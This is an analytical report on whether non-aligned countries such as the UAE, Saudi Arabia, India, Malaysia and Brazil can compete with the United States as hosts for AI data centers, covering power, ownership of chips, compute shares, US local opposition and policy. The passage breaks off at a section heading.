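# Non-aligned countries as rivals to American AI infrastructure, and the effect of allied policy

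## What AI data centers need, and which countries offer it

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that develop and run artificial intelligence models. Most of the world's large ones are in the United States. During the 2020s, the governments of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar, India, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and several smaller countries have offered electricity, land and quick permits to attract the companies that build them. These countries deal with both the United States and China, and are often called "non-aligned". Whether they compete with the United States as homes for AI, or only rent space to it, depends on who owns the buildings and equipment. It also depends on American policy, which changed in November 2026, when the Commerce Department set new license rules for AI chips and for the remote use of foreign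 data centers.

### Inside the fence

Everything in an AI data center is there to support its AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. The chips sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall, and fast links let thousands of chips work on one job. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected the power density of AI servers to rise another fourfold by 2027, after an elevenfold rise between 2020 and 2025.

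Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips and transfer the heat from the liquid to water. They then release the heat outdoors, either by evaporating some of the water, which uses a lot of it, or by blowing outside air over refrigerator coils, which saves water but works less well in hotter air. Neither method is ideal in the Gulf, which is hot and short of fresh water.

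A site needs a grid connection or its own power plant (often both), diesel generators for emergencies, and increasingly batteries, because the load of an AI data center can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. In the United States, grid connections have become so slow that developers are turning to gas turbines on site. The IEA doubts that this is always quicker, because turbines are scarce and a site that relies on them has to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it needs. Because of these delays, a government elsewhere with spare generation can try to attract developers by offering a shorter "time to power", the industry's term for the time from choosing a site to receiving enough electricity to run it. The last requirement is fiber-optic cable to the outside world, which for most of these countries means undersea cable.

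Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that serves OpenAI, will need as much electricity as the city of Seattle, cost $32 billion to build and equip, and take about two years to complete. A small country can host one campus of this size, but hosting many is much harder. Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts in total by late 2027, and 30 gigawatts is about 5% of US generating capacity but 90% of Britain's.

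### Counting capacity

The industry measures data centers by electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), and one campus can have several correct figures. IT power is what the computers alone can draw. Total facility power adds cooling and other overhead, and its ratio to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the New Carlisle campus of Amazon and the AI company Anthropic as the largest site in operation as of November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of IT power and a planned 1,925 MW in 2028. At the PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google), the finished campus would need about 2,300 MW in total. A newspaper could therefore correctly describe New Carlisle as a site of one gigawatt or of more than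 two. Anyone comparing an announced campus in the Gulf with a running one in Texas needs to check whether each figure is for IT or total power, and for current or planned capacity. Epoch AI's figures are also estimates from sources such as satellite images and permits, and it estimates that about a fifth of them differ from the true value by more than a factor of 1.4.

A data center's power capacity is also only a rough guide to its compute, the computing power available to develop and run models. Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the work of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. New Carlisle has more power capacity than Stargate Abilene, but Epoch AI puts it at 818,000 H100-equivalents and Abilene at about 1,019,000, because the two sites use different chips.

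### Training, inference and distance

Training makes a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. The chips used for training must be close together because they constantly exchange data, but they can be far from users because no one is waiting for a reply. Heather West of the consultancy Eurasia Group said in GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers* that training can happen almost anywhere.

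The sources disagree about whether inference needs to run near users. West says it does because small delays matter, and Aykut, Jung and colleagues (2026) agree in *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, a study for the International Finance Corporation. Epoch AI calculated the delay and disagrees. Light in a fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a reply from Texas reaches Tokyo, 10,000 kilometers away, in about 50 milliseconds. The model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand-word reply. Real cables take detours, and the question has to travel too, but few people typing to a model would notice even if the delay tripled.

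Epoch AI's argument is therefore stronger for chatbots and similar uses, but not for self-driving cars or video games, where a delay of a fraction of a second matters. Some inference also has to stay near its users because, as Aykut and colleagues point out, some laws require companies to store data inside a country's borders.

Training can be done far from users, which favors remote countries with cheap power. But Aykut and colleagues see "limited opportunity" in it for most emerging economies, because it demands massive, continuous power and an advanced grid. The Uptime Institute's *Capacity allocation and the next generation of AI-era KPIs* (2026) likewise reports that training clusters often run close to their peak for long periods. Epoch AI's best guess in 2025 was that companies would keep training each model in a single data center for another two years, by which time the largest run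 might need around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A country that wants that work would therefore need one enormous site rather than several medium-sized ones.

### Who owns which layer

A data center has layers, and each can have a different owner:

- the land and the power supply
- the building, with its cooling
- the chips
- the cloud service that rents out computing time on them
- the AI model that runs there
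- the customers' data and business

Specialist developers such as Equinix and Digital Realty often secure the land and power permits and construct the building. A hyperscaler then leases the space and installs its own hardware. The company whose model runs on the chips may in turn rent that hardware. Epoch AI notes that most developers of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) do not own the chips they use.

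A data center campus in Malaysia might use Malaysian land and electricity, while a Singaporean developer owns the building, an American company owns the chips and cloud service, and the customers are banks in Jakarta. A map would count it as Malaysian compute. The Malaysian government could cut off the power or refuse a permit, but that falls far short of deciding what the chips do. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, make the same distinction between activity in a country and activity by companies headquartered there, and they add that neither "alone establishes government control".

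The chip layer is very concentrated. At the end of 2025 five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024. Investment across borders is more mixed. Aykut and colleagues give a table of announced foreign investment in data centers from 2016 to September 2025, in which North American companies account for $426 billion out of roughly $800 billion. Companies from the UAE account for $75 billion, nearly all of it in Western Europe and North America. The Emirates are landlords at home and investors in other people's data centers, including American ones. (The table leaves out what any country's companies build on their own soil.)

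### What "non-aligned" means here

The term "non-aligned" comes from the Cold War. The Non-Aligned Movement held its first summit in Belgrade in 1961, and its founders asked members to follow an independent foreign policy and to stay out of alliances and basing deals that served great-power rivalry. It now has about 120 members, including the Gulf states, India, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Brazil is an observer.

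Membership in the Non-Aligned Movement is a poor guide to how a country behaves over AI. Qatar is a member, yet it hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East. A better working definition of a non-aligned country is one that does substantial technology business with both the United States and China and has not committed itself to either side. "Committed" is open to interpretation, and three countries are hard to classify because they are "major non-NATO allies" of the United States, a legal status that eases arms sales and military cooperation but does not oblige the United States to defend them.

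Brazil received the status in 2019 but still easily fits the definition. Aykut and colleagues count $41 billion of Chinese data center projects announced there in 2025. Most of these must have been announced in the last months of the year, because their table, which stops in September, shows only $6 billion from all of East Asia and the Pacific to all of Latin America. Some of the projects may never be built, but a government firmly aligned with the United States would be unlikely to welcome them.

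Thailand is harder to classify. It has been a treaty partner of the United States since the Manila Pact of 1954 and a major non-NATO ally since 2003. Chinese companies announced data center projects there in 2025, but that alone is weak evidence of non-alignment, because they did the same in South Korea and France, neither of which is considered non-aligned. Unlike those two countries, however, Thailand has bought Chinese tanks and ordered a Chinese submarine, so it belongs on the list of non-aligned countries.

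Qatar fits least well on the list of non-aligned countries. It hosts an American base and has had formal US ally status since 2022. In an executive order of October 2025, President Trump undertook to treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States, though a later president could revoke the order. Qatar's biggest dealings with China are in natural gas, under 27-year contracts, rather than in technology. It stays on the list because of its trade and diplomacy.

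### The hosts

Emerging economies receive about 40% of the world's announced foreign data center projects, but a smaller share of the money. The main recipients among them are Malaysia, India and Brazil. S&P Global, the financial data company, judged in 2025 that other countries were far behind the United States and China, and were building partly to avoid relying too heavily on either.

| Hosts | What they offer | What complicates it | Source |
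|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf states: UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar | Governments eager to diversify their economies; nuclear and solar power in the UAE | Conflict in the region, which may affect where companies build | S&P Global; Aykut and colleagues; IEA |
| India | A large and fast-growing home market | A draft policy that favors domestic hardware and software | S&P Global |
| Southeast Asia: Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand | Room to build near crowded Singapore; simpler permits in Malaysia and Indonesia | Electricity mostly from fossil fuels | GZERO Media; Aykut and colleagues |
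| Brazil | Electricity that is more than 80% renewable; undersea cables | Drought and disputes over water | Aykut and colleagues; S&P Global |
| Smaller entrants: Trinidad and Tobago, Costa Rica, Mauritius, Kenya | Natural gas in Trinidad; 98% renewable electricity in Costa Rica | Limited power and water for very large sites | GZERO Media |

### How the world's compute divides

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* provides the most recent estimate, dated October 27, 2026. It uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so covers Europe, Japan, South Korea and Singapore as well as every country in the table, so the non-aligned share is smaller than 18%, perhaps much smaller. The estimate counts chips by location, so the 18% includes chips that American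 companies own in Malaysia.

In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China had 15%, which left about a tenth for the rest. Comparing this with the newer estimate doesn't show that the rest of the world has gained ground, because the methods differed and the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10% to 20% of world AI supercomputer performance.

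S&P Global put the United States at 39% of the IT power of all data centers, for AI or not, and China at 22%, which left 39% for all other countries combined. Those countries are well established as places to keep servers, but they have much less of the capacity that matters for AI.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and 18% of that is about 3 million. The largest single training run that Epoch AI projects for 2027 would use most of those 3 million. The comparison is a little unfair, because the world total has been more than tripling every year, but it shows the scale of what a new center of AI development would need.

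### Three meanings of "competitive alternative"

People who call these countries competitive alternatives to the United States can mean quite different things by it. Three of them need separate tests.

1. The site test. Can an American company get computing power there more cheaply, or sooner, than at home? The evidence is in construction costs, electricity prices and time to power.
2. The developer test. Can companies that are not American develop frontier models there? They would need a very large cluster for months at a time, on terms that let them use it as they like, and the people to make something of it.
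3. The independence test. Could the country keep supplying computing power if Washington wanted it to stop? That depends on who owns and services the chips, whose permission they need, and whether anyone else could replace them.

Suppose Microsoft opens a campus in India a year earlier than it could have in Virginia. India has passed the site test, but if Microsoft fills the campus with its own work, an Indian company hoping to train a frontier model is no better off. If the US government ordered Microsoft to drop a customer there, India's ownership of the land and power lines would not restore that customer's computing time.

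## The case that AI computing will move to countries with cheap power

Many industry observers expect American companies to place a growing share of their AI computing abroad. They reason that demand for compute is growing faster than the United States can build data centers, partly because grid connections and equipment are scarce and partly because voters don't want data centers nearby. Host countries offer power, land and quick permits, and some have a lot of money. Companies can do much of their AI work far from its users, so they will put their chips wherever they can start using them soonest.

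Jesse Marks made this case for the Gulf in *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, published in September 2026 by the Arab Gulf States Institute, a research group in Washington. Marks writes that Silicon Valley is looking for ways to move some of its computing offshore, and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE are positioning themselves to receive it. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, expects the Gulf to be prominent in AI. Alexander finished the first draft days before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and kept that forecast after adding a section on the war. Cornell (2026), in *Powering data centers in emerging markets*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, extends the argument to emerging economies in general. Çalık Enerji, a Turkish energy company, supported the paper,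 which gives Turkey a prominent place.

Most of these writers expect host countries to take work that the United States has no room for, not to compete with it. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued that the Gulf deals would increase the computing power available to American companies. The Gulf governments want a more lasting role, and the Middle East Institute describes their core goal as making the region a "critical and trusted AI node". Even if the whole argument is right, it shows only that these countries are good sites for American data centers, so they could pass the site test and still fail the developer and independence tests.

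### Power and equipment

The premise about demand is the easiest to accept. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion in 2026. OpenAI has announced plans for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and another 10 gigawatts of chips designed with Broadcom. If it builds all of that, it will need about as much power as the low end of Epoch AI's forecast for all American AI data centers combined in late 2027.

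The grid is expanding much more slowly. New American power plants took an average of five years to get connected in 2023, up from less than two years between 2000 and 2007. Data centers also wait to be connected, typically for one to three years in the United States but up to seven in Northern Virginia, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. New transmission lines would help, but the country built only about 700 miles a year between 2017 and 2021, down from 2,000 a year between 2012 and 2016.

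Utilities also need large transformers, which change electricity from one voltage to another. Manufacturers make each one to order, and North American buyers now wait more than two years on average and sometimes five. Imports met 71% of American demand for them in 2023. In 2026 the White House restricted the use of some foreign equipment on the grid, which Marks expects to worsen the shortage in the near term. Other countries also have trouble getting transformers, but their utilities may still be able to buy the equipment that the United States restricts.

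On-site gas turbines let American developers avoid waiting for a grid connection. xAI runs its Colossus data center in Tennessee on roughly 460 MW of gas turbines, and Stargate Abilene used turbines for part of its first phase. Getting the equipment takes one to two years, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that using turbines can still save a year or more. They think that without on-site turbines, American projects would take about as long as German ones. American developers are also adopting on-site power faster than developers in most other major economies, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

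On-site power has limits, though. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, says it has sold out through 2028. Their electricity usually costs more than grid power, and turbines suit a site of a few hundred megawatts better than one of several gigawatts. Most operators therefore plan to use turbines only until they get a grid connection. Gas turbines also don't reduce local opposition to a data center, and their pollution may increase it.

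### Public opposition

In a Gallup poll from early March 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own area, and 48% strongly opposed one (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). More people objected to a data center than to a nuclear power plant, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026).

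Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, according to two University of Pennsylvania polls reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. PhillyVoice reported that support fell from 21% to 14% and that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans were opposed.

Gallup and Annenberg got very different results (70% and 49%) in nearly the same weeks of early 2026, probably because about 30% of Annenberg's respondents took neither side, compared with about 2% of Gallup's. Annenberg's 12-point rise is therefore better evidence of a trend than any comparison between the two polls. Some of these opinions may also be weakly held. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026), a summary of Pew Research Center polling, reports that many people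 were unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them.

Voters acted on these views in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Localities in ten states voted on 41 ballot measures on data centers. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) calls this the largest wave of such votes on record. Voters sided against data centers in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four places there banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, which would exclude any large AI campus, and five others approved outright bans.

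A developer that loses a vote in one Ohio town can try the next county or another state before it considers Saudi Arabia, so blocked projects won't necessarily go abroad. Cornell's best example of relocation is Singapore, which stopped approving new data centers in 2019. Developers went to the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor, where capacity grew from 10 MW in 2021 to about 1,600 MW. But Singapore is a city-state, so developers had nowhere else in the country to build, and Johor is just across a narrow strait.

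Statewide restrictions are more serious. Brookings reported in August 2026 that bills for statewide moratoriums were advancing in some states with bipartisan support, and that some counties already had moratoriums. The Annenberg Public Policy Center said that New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers. Texas matters most because it has been one of the easiest states to build in. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

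On November 19 the Senate passed a bill to shorten permit reviews for power plants and transmission lines, and sent it to the House. The bill would help the grid more than it would help a developer whose chosen town has voted against the project.

### Are the host countries faster?

Despite these obstacles, the United States has one of the fastest times to power in the world, according to Brookings. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a large data center in each of ten countries takes to go from project approval to running its first chips. The UAE was fastest at about 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. Most of the others took two to three years, and Germany took 42 months.

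The UAE can build AI infrastructure quickly because its officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first, while an American developer may have to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. Alexander also sees centralized rule as an advantage for the Gulf, but admits that depending on a few officials and royals can lead to wasted money and sudden changes of policy.

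A two-month lead is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates and would hardly justify moving a data center to another continent. But the UAE's figure excludes delays from the war with Iran, and the American figure is based on a favorable state such as Texas and counts only the time after a project has its main permits. Local opposition mostly delays or stops projects before that point, so the 24-month figure probably understates how hard it has become to build in the United States.

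Phillips-Robins and colleagues also built a financial model of a 100 MW data center, in which the United States ranks second of the ten countries. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A year's delay costs the owner more than doubling the electricity price would, so a host country gains more by connecting a site quickly than by selling it cheap power.

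Finland and Canada, two of the four countries that would overtake the United States, are American allies. If American politics drives companies abroad, they don't have to choose a non-aligned country. The UAE and India are the only non-aligned countries in the model, so it can't show how Saudi Arabia, Malaysia or Brazil would compare.

India would need to build data centers faster to benefit. The American company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100 MW data center there, while OpenAI switched on the first 147 MW at Abilene in 13 months. These are extreme cases, and the two periods may not have been measured from the same stage. Weak grids are also common in emerging economies. Cornell cites World Bank figures that companies in low- and middle-income countries have 10 to 15 power outages a month, and notes that backup equipment can add 10% to 20% to the cost of a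 data center.

Gulf money is also a weaker reason to move than it appears. The region's sovereign wealth funds manage more than $5 trillion, but they can invest it anywhere, and much of it goes to the United States, where it helps the country build more computing capacity at home. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped found the Stargate project, and in October 2025 it joined a group that bought Aligned Data Centers, one of the largest American operators.

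The premise that AI work can move is largely right for training, but that mobility helps every remote site with spare power, including those in rural America.

The remaining argument is that some work will overflow abroad, as some already has, because American grids and equipment makers are struggling to meet enormous demand and public opposition is growing. In August 2026 the San Francisco company Together AI agreed to use 250 MW of data center power in Saudi Arabia through Humain, a state-backed AI company there, according to Gizmodo's *Fleeing Data Center Backlash at Home, American AI Startup Sets Up Shop*. That is about a quarter of the IT power now running at New Carlisle. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that host countries generally build faster than the United States. A large shift abroad would probably require American projects to slow down by about a year, most likely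 because states such as Texas had turned against data centers.

### President Trump's threat

The argument also assumes that the US government will let American companies build data centers abroad. On November 20, 2026, President Trump told reporters that companies doing so would face "a tremendous tax" (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). His reason was that "China will take all of them".

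Trump did not make clear how far he meant to go. He said the government would not allow companies to build abroad, then said that "if they do that, they can", but that they would pay the tax. He also said that a planned data center in Finland would not go ahead (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). Finland belongs to NATO, so the threat was not limited to countries that do business with China. Trump gave no details of the tax and admitted that White House officials had not heard of it. By early December no order, tax rate or bill had become public.

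For now the threat costs companies nothing, but it makes planning harder. A large campus takes about two years to build, so a company that starts one abroad has to guess whether the tax will exist when the campus opens.

A tax on companies that build data centers abroad might also miss those that rent them. Together AI, for example, is using Humain's data centers instead of building its own. If renting escaped the tax, American companies would have a reason to let Gulf companies own the buildings and perhaps the chips. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026), an article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, suggested that uncertainty over American policy could give the region's technology companies an edge. Those companies would still need American chips, and the new license rules also cover remote use.

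## The case that host countries will stay dependent on American suppliers

Skeptics may accept that companies will build a lot of AI infrastructure abroad but doubt that host countries would gain much influence from it. Dozens of countries can offer land and electricity, but the chips, cloud software, leading models and most of the customers come from elsewhere, usually the United States. On this view, a host country collects rent and sells electricity while the companies decide what the computers do.

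*The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, argues that no state except the United States and China can realistically secure every layer of AI, "regardless of capital deployed". That would limit the Gulf states, whose main advantage is capital. Liu and Turobov divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to chip design. They find that companies from the Gulf and Southeast Asia mostly supply a few elements, often in only one or two layers. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports.

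The oiip standard is hard to meet, though. Even the United States isn't fully independent, because it gets its best chips from Taiwan. It is more useful to ask what a host could do if a supplier cut it off, and whether it could do enough damage in return to make the supplier hesitate. In a February 2026 paper on AI sovereignty, Brookings recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries work out where they depend on others, buy from several suppliers and insist on systems that are easy to switch. This is reasonable for cloud software but hard to do for AI chips, where Nvidia has few rivals.

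### Who owns the data centers and chips

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, distinguishes three senses in which a country can have AI compute: the data centers are on its territory, its companies own them, or its companies design the chips inside. The paper surveys nine public cloud companies that together hold about 70% of the world market and counts their cloud regions, which are clusters of large, linked data centers.

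ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that Hawkins and colleagues found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions, spread across 33 countries. The United States had 26 of the regions with AI chips, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only host in South America. When the researchers counted only regions with a domestic owner, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualified. Most of the chips were Nvidia's, regardless of where the data center was.

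The ownership result is weaker than it looks. Three of the nine companies were American, three Chinese and three European, so no country in the Gulf or Southeast Asia could have qualified. A data center belonging to G42, a state-linked technology company in Abu Dhabi, would not have counted. The result is also based on the number of regions, not their size. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local companies may add meaningful capacity.

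For a broader study, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 775 data center projects, some only planned, in 123 countries outside the United States. They recorded who operated each project, defining an operator as whoever runs the data center or provides its cloud service. They weighted the projects by investment because few owners publish how many chips they have.

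| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese (including inside China) | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | about 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for about half of the investment. Excluding projects with no known operator, the American share of investment rises to 75%. This share matters legally because the US government can order American companies to hand over data that they store abroad. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States has some legal claim over 76% of the world's compute, made up of the 54% on its own soil and 48% of the compute elsewhere. How much control this claim gives the United States depends on whether the companies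 cooperate and whether the host government objects.

The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf deals of 2025. The sample also isn't random, because the researchers found many projects by asking an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects". Even so, it shows that hosts differ. India had more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, so it may be less of a landlord than other hosts. But every AI project that disclosed its GPUs used American designs.

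Some hosts now want to own the chips as well as the land. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that governments outside the United States support, and Epoch AI estimates that these made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies, rather than states, seem to own most of the equipment. Humain, the Saudi company, has agreed to buy up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs over three years, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), though it may put some of them in American data centers. A host that owns its chips can choose its customers and keep the profit, within the limits of its US export licenses, but it still has to buy the next generation from Nvidia.

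American companies also sell "sovereign" products to governments that worry about depending on them. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* reviewed such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and found that they give buyers more control over infrastructure and data. But the study concluded, in a passage that CIO Dive quoted, that buyers would remain "structurally dependent on them for the long-term".

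### What the hosts gain

A host country still earns some money from electricity sales and taxes. A data center that draws 100 MW all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the utility would collect about $44 million, but it has to pay for fuel and new power plants from that revenue. Tax revenue depends on the incentives the government gave to win the project, and Brookings notes that some countries offer substantial subsidies.

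Jobs are a weaker benefit. Americans who oppose data centers often complain that they create few jobs, and there is little reason to expect more abroad. Most of G42's 20,000 jobs probably don't come from maintaining data centers, because it is a technology company with many lines of business.

The host country also has to supply water for cooling. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) reports that evaporative cooling in hot climates takes 1.8 to 3 liters of water for every kilowatt-hour the computers use. At that rate, 100 MW of computers would need roughly four to seven million liters a day.

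Phenomenal World argues that two decades of Gulf investment in American technology companies brought the region little technology transfer. Local engineers may learn more from data centers built in the Gulf than they did from those investments, but they would mostly learn about power, cooling and running large clusters, and training a model takes different skills.

Local developers probably benefit most from computing power that the host can reserve for them. The UAE sought a significant part of its proposed 500,000 chips a year for G42, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*. The World Bank points out that compute is easy to trade across borders, so a country can often rent what it needs. In normal times, renting is cheaper than building. A domestic reserve is worth the extra cost mainly to a government that fears losing access to foreign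 cloud services.

### Offshore finance and oil

Like a host country, an offshore financial center such as the Cayman Islands looks after other people's assets for a fee and relies on systems it doesn't control. *The Compute Hierarchy*, from the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS Research & Advisory, compares the big cloud companies with dollar clearing and SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. Whoever runs such a hub can watch what passes through it and cut a user off.

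The comparison with tax havens fails because data centers are harder to move than money. A bank can move money out of the Cayman Islands in seconds, but a company that leaves a data center abandons the building and the power connection, even if the host lets it ship the chips home. The host may also have built power plants for that one customer, so both sides have more to lose from a dispute than a bank and a tax haven do.

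Taking over American data centers would give Gulf states less lasting power than taking over oil fields did. Vili Lehdonvirta, one of the three researchers behind the cloud survey, told the New York Times that countries producing computing power could gain the kind of influence that oil producers have had. Saudi Arabia's oil industry also began under an American company. Standard Oil of California won its concession there in 1933, and by 1980 the Saudi state owned the whole operation. But an oil field keeps producing for decades after a government takes it over, while a seized data center would fall behind within a few years. The companies that make new chips would have strong reason not to sell them to the government that seized it.

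### From host to developer of models

A country can develop its own models by building on ones whose developers have published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi built the first version of its reasoning model, K2 Think, on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That version came out in September 2025, a month before Washington reportedly licensed Nvidia to start shipping advanced chips to American customers in the UAE, so it didn't depend on those shipments.

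The second version, in January 2026, used the university's own base model. MBZUAI (2026) called it "fully sovereign", although Cerebras, an American chip company, was a partner in the release. The university's Institute of Foundation Models works in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi. "Sovereign" here means that the UAE controls the model and its training recipe. That control is valuable, but it doesn't mean the country could have made the model alone.

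On September 3, 2026, the institute released K2 Horizon, a family of six models. The largest has 375 billion parameters, or weights. The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) described the release as complete, but a day later Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, found that the promised training data were still missing.

The largest model scored 47 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports that this was 30 points more than its predecessor, which must have scored about 17. That is very fast progress, but the article still describes the institute as closing a gap. The strongest models of 2026 came from American companies, and Chinese companies led among those that publish their weights.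 One index score doesn't show how many months behind the UAE was.

Host countries also lag far behind in training compute. Dror Poleg, a writer who charts Epoch AI's data, finds that the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models as of August 2026. The UAE shares the small remainder with Europe, Japan, South Korea and the rest of the world. The database covers only selected models, but the imbalance is too large for that to explain it.

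Saudi Arabia is further behind than the UAE. Humain launched an Arabic chat app in August 2025, and the Arab Gulf States Institute described the country's AI strategy at the time as more modest than the UAE's and aimed at domestic uses. OpenAI's open models run in Saudi data centers, and Phenomenal World expects xAI to train its own models there. Hosting xAI's frontier training would not make Saudi Arabia a frontier developer itself. Both Gulf countries also have to compete for talent with the United States, which remains the top destination for the best AI researchers.

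Funding a research institute has therefore brought the UAE partway to passing the developer test. Renting land to American companies would not have produced K2 Horizon, though a guaranteed share of the chips on that land could help develop its successors.

### What hosts could do to the United States

American companies can also become dependent on host countries. Brookings warns that if these companies put much of their computing in a few foreign sites, the host governments could use that as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and moving the work elsewhere would be slow and expensive. A host could cut the power, hold up permits, or use its own laws to make a company disclose data or change how it operates.

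Host countries' leverage is small for now, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. But a single company could be much more exposed than the United States as a whole. If a developer put its only large training cluster in Abu Dhabi, a dispute there could stop it from training its next model while barely affecting the rest of the industry.

A host may also be able to use its leverage only once. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* lists cheap energy for data centers among the things a country could threaten to withhold, but says such leverage may be "a depreciating asset", since providers would respond by moving elsewhere. A government that cut off one American data center campus would probably never get another. The threat is therefore most believable from a government that already expects to lose American business.

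Host countries would be less dependent if they owned the chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, argues that foreigners will "think twice" about cutting off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. This argument applies only partly to countries that host chips belonging to others, because they can shut the chips down but can't put them to other uses as an owner could.

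Brookings compares the danger with American dependence on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Companies concentrated production there because it was efficient, and this left the United States with a strategic weakness. If training clusters became similarly concentrated abroad, Washington might have to promise to defend them. Some hosts would welcome that promise, which could be worth more to a small Gulf state than the rent from the clusters.

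Brookings calls the analogy to Taiwan's chipmaking imperfect and doubts that data centers will become as concentrated. A bigger difference is that Taiwan's factories depend on skills nobody else has matched, while American companies already know how to build data centers. Losing the factories would cut off most new advanced chips for everyone, including the Gulf. American companies could replace a lost campus in about two years if they could get the chips and the power. Two years is a long time in AI, so the loss could still be serious for the company concerned, but it wouldn't stop its competitors.

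## Whether the United States should build abroad or keep AI computing at home

Americans disagree about how much AI computing should go abroad. Some want to sell American chips and cloud services to as many countries as possible, while others want to keep the most advanced computing in the United States or with close allies. These positions are more compatible than they appear, because selling AI abroad and building data centers abroad are separate decisions. An American company can serve a customer in Jakarta from Texas, and Nvidia can sell chips to a Saudi company without any American company building a data center there.

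President Trump has backed both sides. In July 2025, he ordered the government to promote AI exports, and on November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department named the first groups of companies it would help. Four days later, he threatened to tax companies that build data centers abroad.

### The case for selling widely

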